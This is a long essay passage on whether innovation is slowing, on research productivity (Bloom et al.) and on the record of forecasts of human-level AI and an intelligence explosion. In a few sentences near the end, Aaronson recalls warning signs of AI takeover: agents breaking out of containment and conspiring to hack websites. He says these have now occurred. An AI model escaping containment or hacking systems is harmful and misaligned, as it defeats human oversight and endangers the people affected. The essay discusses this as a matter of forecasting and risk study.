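Both can be checked against official counts. The 1916 figure comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office's *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008), after subtracting grants to foreign residents. The 1985 figure comes from the same office's *U.S. Patent Statistics, Calendar Years 1963 to 2007*, and the later ones from FRED's *U.S. Granted Patents* (2021), a Federal Reserve data series. The population figures are Census estimates.

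| Year | Patents to US residents | Per million people | Share of 1916 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1916 | 40,125 | 394 | 100% |
| 1985 | 39,555 | 166 | 42% |
| 1999 | 83,911 | 301 | 76% |
| 2003 | 87,901 | 303 | 77% |
| 2013 | 133,593 | 423 | 107% |
| 2019 | 167,115 | 509 | 129% |

Bailey's figure for 1999 was right. Smart's 95% was too high for the years he could have seen, but he was right about the direction. The rate passed its 1916 peak in 2013 and was 29% above it by 2019, so Huebner's bell curve no longer fits his own measure.

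Patent counts also depend on law, policy and office routine, so this increase doesn't mean Americans had become 29% more inventive. In 1979 the number of patents fell by 26% because the patent office had run short of money to print approved patents, although inventors filed almost as many applications as in the year before. In 1982 Congress gave patent appeals to a single new court, which strengthened the position of patent holders and made patents more attractive to companies. Grants to US residents jumped by 31% between 2009 and 2010, far too quickly for a change in inventiveness to be the likely cause. Huebner's critics therefore can't reject the fall after 1916 as evidence of a limit and still use the recovery as evidence of acceleration.

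### Falling productivity without a ceiling

Huebner's better argument was that dividing by population understated the decline, because other inputs to innovation had grown much faster. In the United States, for example, education spending per person rose sixfold after inflation between 1950 and 2002, while the population did not quite double. If people put more and more into innovation and get only a little more out of it, innovation must be getting harder.

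Fifteen years later, economists tested that idea with far better data. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treated long-run growth as the product of two quantities:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, so the count also includes money spent on equipment. Its best-known example is Moore's law. Doubling the density of components on a chip came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributed about 94% less to the growth rate, but density kept growing by about 35% a year because companies hired so many more researchers.

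*Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from the economics of innovation newsletter What's New Under the Sun, reviews the other cases. Research effort on maize and soybean yields rose at least sixfold, or more than twentyfold on a narrower definition, but yields grew no faster. Wheat and cotton were partial exceptions, with long periods when steady effort produced steady growth. In medicine, the years of life saved per clinical trial or publication rose for a time, mostly before 1990, and later fell. At most large US companies, sales growth per researcher fell from one decade to the next, and other economists found the same decline in Germany and a sharper one in China. Research on AI software shows a similar decline.

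Research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves about every 13 years. Bloom and colleagues, quoted by EdCentral, concluded that the country therefore has to double its research effort in that time just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

One objection is that the studies measure the wrong output, because crop scientists also work on resistance to pests and drought, which may not raise average yields. But this would explain the figures for maize only if the share of research aimed at yields had fallen by 83–95%, which is hard to believe.

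A subtler objection is that a constant flow of ideas always looks like a slowdown in percentage terms. A cook who invents one recipe a year adds 10% to a collection of ten recipes but only 1% to a collection of a hundred, though inventing a recipe has not become any harder. The newsletter responds that researchers also get better tools as the economy grows. Standard growth models assumed that these tools would let a fixed number of researchers sustain a constant percentage rate, but the data contradict this. The finding therefore stands, but the recipe example shows that "harder to find" means harder to sustain the usual rate of growth, not necessarily harder to have the next idea.

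*The Rising Returns to R&D* disputes that a shortage of ideas explains falling growth per researcher. It argues that research still brings good returns to the company that does it, but that new discoveries make rivals' earlier work obsolete sooner, which could lower growth per researcher across the economy.

Bloom and colleagues found that progress requires more and more research effort, but they found no ceiling like the one in Huebner's curve, which leaves a fixed number of developments to find however much effort people make. In their account, total progress continues for as long as people keep increasing that effort. For example, if Huebner had divided progress in chip density by the number of chip researchers, he would have found a steep decline, even though chip density was undergoing one of the fastest sustained improvements in the history of technology.

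The growing need for researchers eventually becomes a problem. If 1% of a fixed workforce did research and the number of researchers doubled every 13 years, everyone would be a researcher after about 86 years. Growth has to slow before then unless the extra researchers come from outside that workforce.

Other measures also suggest a decline. *The Innovation Paradox* (2023) places Huebner's result beside later findings that inventors are older at their first invention and produce fewer patents on average. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) collects studies of whether new work replaces what came before or merely adds to it. In one of them, Funk and Owen-Smith examined 2.9 million US patents from 1977 to 2005 and found that the average patent had become less disruptive. They counted a patent as disruptive if later patents cited it but not the older patents it had built on. A known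 weakness of this measure is that longer citation lists lower the score even if the inventions are just as original.

### Whether AI has changed the trend

AI systems are the obvious source of extra researchers. So far, studies show that they bring large gains at the early stages of research and smaller ones at the end. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that scientists post before formal review. Scientists who began drafting with language models then produced many more papers. But a tool that speeds up writing can increase the number of papers without leading to any new discoveries.

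*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, including many that used older kinds of AI. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, were cited more and led projects earlier. Part of that gap may exist because ambitious or well-funded researchers adopt new tools first. The range of topics across science shrank by nearly 5% as researchers gathered around problems with plenty of data. If AI mostly speeds up work on established problems, it could raise output for years but leave fewer new fields to exploit later.

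Software shows the gap between effort and result most clearly. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) discusses evidence that AI has increased the lines of code programmers produce more than tenfold, but has increased the number of finished releases far less. By the standard of Bloom and colleagues, progress has risen modestly while productivity per line has fallen.

AI research may be following the pattern Bloom and colleagues described, but over about a year instead of decades. At Anthropic, by rough estimates, doubling the pace of progress took about ten times the labour. Ideas may be getting harder to find as fast as ever, but the supply of researchers no longer depends on how many people a country can train.

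In mathematics, AI has produced results faster than anyone can classify them. A historian compiling a book like Bunch and Hellemans's could count OpenAI's release of 372 results in October 2026 as one event or as several hundred. If the historian judged all of them important, that one day would equal more than fifteen years of developments at the rate Huebner's curve gives for 2026, whereas a single entry would add almost nothing to the count. Extending the list therefore can't settle his forecast for 2024 and after, because the answer would depend mostly on how the historian counts.

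### Artificial intelligence as Huebner's exception

Huebner offered a second explanation for his data, which was that the human brain, rather than technology, might be reaching its limits. He wrote that people already received more information than they could process, so giving them more would not make them more inventive. He listed inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again: better ways of filtering information, improvements to the brain, a genetically engineered organism of high intelligence, and artificial intelligence.

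These are close to Vinge's own routes to superhuman intelligence. If the brain is the limit, Huebner's decline is what happens while humans do all the inventing, and Vinge was forecasting what happens after that. The decline would even strengthen one part of Vinge's case, since he thought that ordinary technical progress would end without greater intelligence.

If the limit is economic, the paper is a more serious challenge to what Vinge expected to follow the arrival of superhuman intelligence. A superhuman mind might quickly develop the remaining 15% of useful technology and then have little left to find. But Huebner's curve does not rule out such a mind, since it allows for about 700 more important developments between 2004 and 2030, and a machine that surpasses people could be one of them.

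Huebner gave no way to decide between the two explanations, and a count of past events can't settle the question, because humans made all the inventions in the book. The claim that technology was 85% complete also depends on the first explanation. If the brain was the limit, his curve measured how much people could discover unaided, and the percentage doesn't measure how much remains for other minds to discover.

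## Expert panels and the record of past forecasts

Huebner, Modis and Kurzweil fitted curves to lists of past events and disagreed about where the curves led. Other critics argued that nobody knew enough to forecast superhuman machines at all. If they were right, their objection applies to confident claims that such machines will never exist as much as to Vinge's predicted dates.

### Nordmann and his grandmother

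In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special issue on the singularity, which included Hanson's article on machine labour. It also included *Singular Simplicity*, in which Alfred Nordmann (2008), a philosopher at Darmstadt Technical University in Germany, denied that technical progress had accelerated.

Nordmann was born in 1956 and thought he had seen less progress than his parents, let alone his grandparents. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. His own lifetime had brought the information age and the contraceptive pill, but little had come of the Moon landings, and biotechnology and nanotechnology had not yet affected him. He attributed the steep rise in productivity after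 1750 to capitalism, which opens new markets and divides labour more finely.

His measure gives a different answer when applied to his own lifetime. Infant mortality in Germany fell by about 90% between his birth and his essay. The earlier fall saved far more children, because far more were dying, so the comparison depends on whether one counts lives saved or the percentage decline. He also wrote that deaths from stroke continued "practically unabated", although the age-adjusted US death rate from stroke had fallen by about 70% since 1970.

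A reader who signed as TomC shared Nordmann's impression at first but abandoned it when he began listing what had changed since about 1957. TomC also made the best reply to the essay, arguing that past acceleration is evidence for a singularity but not a condition of it. The main question is whether anyone can build a self-improving AI, which Nordmann hardly discussed. The argument supports Good and Vinge more than Kurzweil, whose forecast depends on past acceleration.

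The argument from experience is still common. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered a reader who used AI at work every day and had written that rapid progress was "not what I am seeing at all". Patel granted that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness. But the reader's experience is evidence about one job, and Patel's forecast is about AI research inside a few companies, which very few people see.

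Nordmann's criticism of extrapolation was stronger. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain implant or sensor, and in 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020, though growth at that rate would have reached the speed of conversation by about 2013. The forecast was wrong. The best result published by 2021 was 90 characters a minute, from a paralysed man who imagined writing by hand, and in 2023 two groups decoded attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. But Nordmann had also thought that real progress would require much more knowledge of how thoughts relate to brain processes, and engineers mostly avoided needing that knowledge by training neural networks on the signals for hand and mouth movements.

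He had described the underlying habit in a 2007 article in the journal *NanoEthics*. A writer supposes that some technology might be possible, then describes a consequence that demands attention now. The "if" turns into a "then", and readers treat a possibility as something on its way. His 2008 essay gives the example of the worry that doctors will have to tell patients about coming diseases that nobody can cure. People who worry about this assume that faster blood tests will soon lead to near-certain predictions of disease, although the tests are a small part of what such predictions would need.

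This is a fair description of much writing about the singularity, but the mistake is forgetting how probable the "if" was, not reasoning conditionally. Someone who gives a 10% chance to superhuman machines by some date, and a 50% chance to disaster if they arrive, should give 5% to disaster by that route. That is more than enough to justify some research. Nordmann worried that such speculation distracts people from existing problems, and whether the distraction is worth it depends on a probability he did not estimate.

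Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, take a related view of more recent debates, which they see as philosophical disagreements about the history of technology more than about the technology itself. That description fits the 2008 dispute better than the present one, because researchers can now test some of the claims on working systems.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

Nordmann also complained that it was getting harder to know whom to believe, because forecasts drew on so many fields that even experts had to take one another's claims on trust. AI researchers at least knew their own field, and in 2008 their main scientific society in the United States, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then the society's president, chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University.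 Its listed members included prominent researchers such as Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Sarit Kraus and David McAllester.

After months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The chairs chose the site partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA. But the chairs stressed that the biologists had faced an urgent problem and had halted some of their own research, whereas AI scientists openly called progress in their field somewhat disappointing.

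Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report does not include that explanation, and it gives no probability, date or argument about whether progress would speed up once machines could design better machines, so outsiders had to rely on the panel's authority.

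The panel nevertheless recommended research into the possibility it doubted. Members felt that scientists needed better methods for understanding and verifying what complex computer systems might do, to minimise unexpected behaviour. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely and distinguish its possible forms, because they expected technical work to show how likely each form was and what risks it carried. This was good advice, and later work on the returns to AI research has done much of what they asked for and made acceleration partly measurable.

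A separate group within the panel looked at nearer-term dangers. It warned that malicious software might one day learn about people and organisations in depth and then act against them in secret. In 2009 the chairs knew of no such case but advised preparing before one appeared.

In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. Selman attributed this mainly to machine perception finally starting to work.

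AI researchers have largely lost the comfort they felt in 2009 about the risks of AI progress. By July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI progress accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories, who include Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Signatories select themselves, so the statement cannot show what most researchers think. But in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

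### Ninety-five dates and a spreadsheet error

Three years after the panel reported, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) checked in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* whether experts had any skill at predicting when human-level AI would arrive. They used 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range.

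Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to predict AI poorly. Experts tend to judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, but someone who predicts the first human-level AI has no earlier case to learn from and may wait decades for the answer. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", or progress through steady work and money, from "insight". Managers can estimate how long the grind of finishing a video game will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will have the insight needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Many forecasters treated AI as grind and expected it to arrive once computers reached a certain level of power, without showing that it needed no new insight.

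The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions fell 16 to 25 years after the forecaster made them: 21 of 62 by experts and 13 of 33 by non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts.

That conclusion was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how people reached their dates, and had counted as experts everyone whose prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than a model or argument. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace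 could find the error only because the data were public.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by the work they did. One group, "AGI researchers," worked on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
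| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, though each is small. The cluster also looks weaker, because if forecasts were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 5 and 100 years, about 31% would fall between 10 and 25 years, close to the 36% in the last row. Clustering is strongest among AGI researchers and futurists, and people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to enter those fields.

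A predicted date that always stays 20 years away can come from sound reasoning. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year should always give even odds of seeing it within about 20 years, however many years have passed without it. The problem is that few forecasters explained their dates this way, or at all.

The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a re-analysis by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, leaving 65 predictions. It found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar numbers of years until the predicted date, and that people who volunteer a date in public tend to give one about a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey. People who expect nothing remarkable for a century have less reason to make a public prediction.

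### Whether forecasters expect to live to see it

A popular explanation for optimistic dates is that forecasters hope the technology will save them from death. Kevin Kelly named this idea the Maes–Garreau law. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the computer scientist Pattie Maes had collected public predictions of when people would copy their minds into computers, and found that each date fell around the forecaster's seventieth birthday, but nobody kept her data.

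The Maes-Garreau law implies that older forecasters should predict a shorter wait for AI. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a 30-year-old would predict it in 50 years and a 60-year-old in 20. AI Impacts found almost no relation between age and the predicted wait, with a correlation of −0.017. Armstrong and Sotala had reached the same conclusion by another method. Of 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

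*AI timeline predictions*, an earlier check of the data, suggested that most forecasters did expect AI before they died. The findings are compatible because most adults who pick a date 20 years away can expect to be alive for it, whatever their motives. The law might still hold for mind copying, which offers a more direct escape from death than human-level AI does. But the evidence doesn't support dismissing early dates for AI as wishful thinking about mortality.

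### How researchers' estimates moved

Surveys avoid some of the bias in volunteered dates. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Other researchers later surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel of AI experts and successful forecasters in the spring of 2026.

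| Respondents | Asked in | Median date for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Several expert groups | 2012–2013 | 2040–2050 |
| AI researchers | 2016 | 2061 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April–May 2026 | 2050 |

The groups and definitions differ, so only the three middle rows are closely comparable. Researchers' estimates hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after ChatGPT appeared. The last panel used a demanding definition, counting AI as general only if it surpassed experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Its members also answered before that autumn's mathematical results.

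The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. In 2023 researchers gave 2047 as the date by which unaided machines would probably outperform people at every task, but 2116 for when machines could fully automate every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the 69-year gap to framing. A machine that does every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. Quoting only one date can make the same researchers look like believers or sceptics.

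Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. The median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's system solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

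Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted such progress in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Earlier that year, experts had disagreed about whether AI would manage it even by 2040, with a quarter putting the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%.

This supports Armstrong and Sotala's view that people cannot predict insights. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which AI proved in November 2026, as Aaronson reported in his post on the vast Lean proof. Because the problem was so old, they had suspected it would not be solved soon. But their distinction between insight and grind has become less clear. If a company can obtain insights by running more copies of a model for longer, when they arrive depends more on money and computing power, which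 forecasters can estimate better.

Todd found that most forecasts of the past 18 months had been too slow. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions of world politics, were among the furthest behind, while AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, Todd had forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do on well-defined problems but correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now, so their record also gives some support to Hanson and More.

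### Scoring Good, Vinge and the panel

Forecasts can be scored fairly only against a clear standard set in advance. Kurzweil judged that 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, the journalist John Rennie objected that Kurzweil had interpreted his own words very generously. For example, Kurzweil counted his prediction of displays built into glasses as correct because some existed, and argued that he had never said they would be common.

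The annual State of AI Report, by the investor Nathan Benaich, grades its earlier predictions more strictly, counting one as right only if every part came true. Of last year's ten predictions, two were right, five partly right and three wrong. But Lee points out that the report's newest forecast, "AGI 2027", comes without a definition, so nobody can say what would make it false.

*Timeline of AI timelines* lists early forecasts that are easier to check, including one by Alan Turing and one by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon.

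| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | Machines pass for human in conversation by 2000 | About 25 years late |
| Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any human work by 1985 | Still false after 41 more years |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, probably by 2000 | At least 26 years late |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Undecided |
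| AAAI panel | 2009 | An intelligence explosion is unlikely | None so far, and no deadline |

Good's forecast was wrong, but he had said only that the machine was more likely than not to be built. If a forecaster gives many events a 60% chance, about 40% of them should not happen, so one failed forecast is weak evidence about his general judgement. It is stronger evidence when combined with Simon's failure, because both men expected human-level machines within a few decades and neither had a good way to estimate how much work remained.

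Vinge's lower limit of 2005 held, since nothing resembling superhuman intelligence appeared before then. His upper limit of 2030 looked doubtful for a long time. As late as 2022, the median AI researcher expected human-level AI around 2060. Today's systems surpass people at proving theorems, but that alone does not meet Vinge's description. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks they have hardly shown that they can pose deep questions or open up new branches of mathematics. Vinge's date will have been right if machines in 2030 surpass the best people in most intellectual fields, but it will be disputed if they do so only in mathematics and programming.

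A correct date would not prove his reasoning correct. His 25-year window was wide enough to be right by chance, and he relied on hardware trends, from which he could infer little about software. A correct date also would not confirm the very short transition he expected, which would have to be tested separately.

The panel's scepticism is the hardest to evaluate. No intelligence explosion has happened, but the panel gave no date by which its absence would confirm their view. Even if one occurred, that alone would not prove the panel wrong, because unlikely events sometimes happen. The acceleration Anthropic has measured is a reason to raise the probability of an intelligence explosion, but it does not prove that the panel's estimate was wrong in 2009.

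Some sceptics of that period did name events that would change their minds. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that 20 years ago he and many colleagues expected warning signs before any AI takeover. AI agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and AI would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps Millennium problems. They thought that would be the time to panic. Aaronson thinks those signs have now arrived, and is impatient with people who keep replacing them with new ones. These sceptics used Nordmann's "if" and "then" properly, because they chose an "if" that anyone could check. People who once accepted the signs as a test should now take runaway self-improvement more seriously, although the signs do not establish that it will happen.

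### The spread of forecasts at the end of 2026

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later they were solving famous open problems. He accepts Ord's point that models have not shown they can pose deep new questions, but thinks this matters less in AI research, because an AI company mainly wants a method that works, whereas mathematicians want understanding. He therefore argues that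 persistence and the ability to connect ideas from different fields will be more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

The comparison is weaker for checking results, because a new training method, unlike a formal proof, may need an expensive test run on scarce computers.

Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together two forecasters who disagree about this. Patel reports that Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's own figure in the conversation was 10–20% over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether, and for how long, better AI could keep improving itself on a roughly fixed stock of computers and data. Erdil thinks the present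 evidence is too weak to assign a high probability to prolonged self-improvement of this kind.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which fits with his 20% chance of an explosion within three years if he expects either a rapid explosion soon or a much slower process. If an explosion would also bring full automation, his estimates put about 7 percentage points of probability on each of the next three years, but fewer than 3 on each year from then until 2040. The median alone doesn't show this difference, and a government that planned only for 2040 would ignore a one-in-five chance of a much earlier explosion. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

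The speed at which some forecasters have changed their dates is a reason for caution. As recently as August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI could replace a company's human researchers before 2029. His was the earliest forecast among Lifland and colleagues, who all now expect it in 2027. Strong new evidence can justify a large change, but people who revise a date by years within a few months should expect to revise it again, in either direction.

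Part of the disagreement will soon be testable. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that in the same year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.
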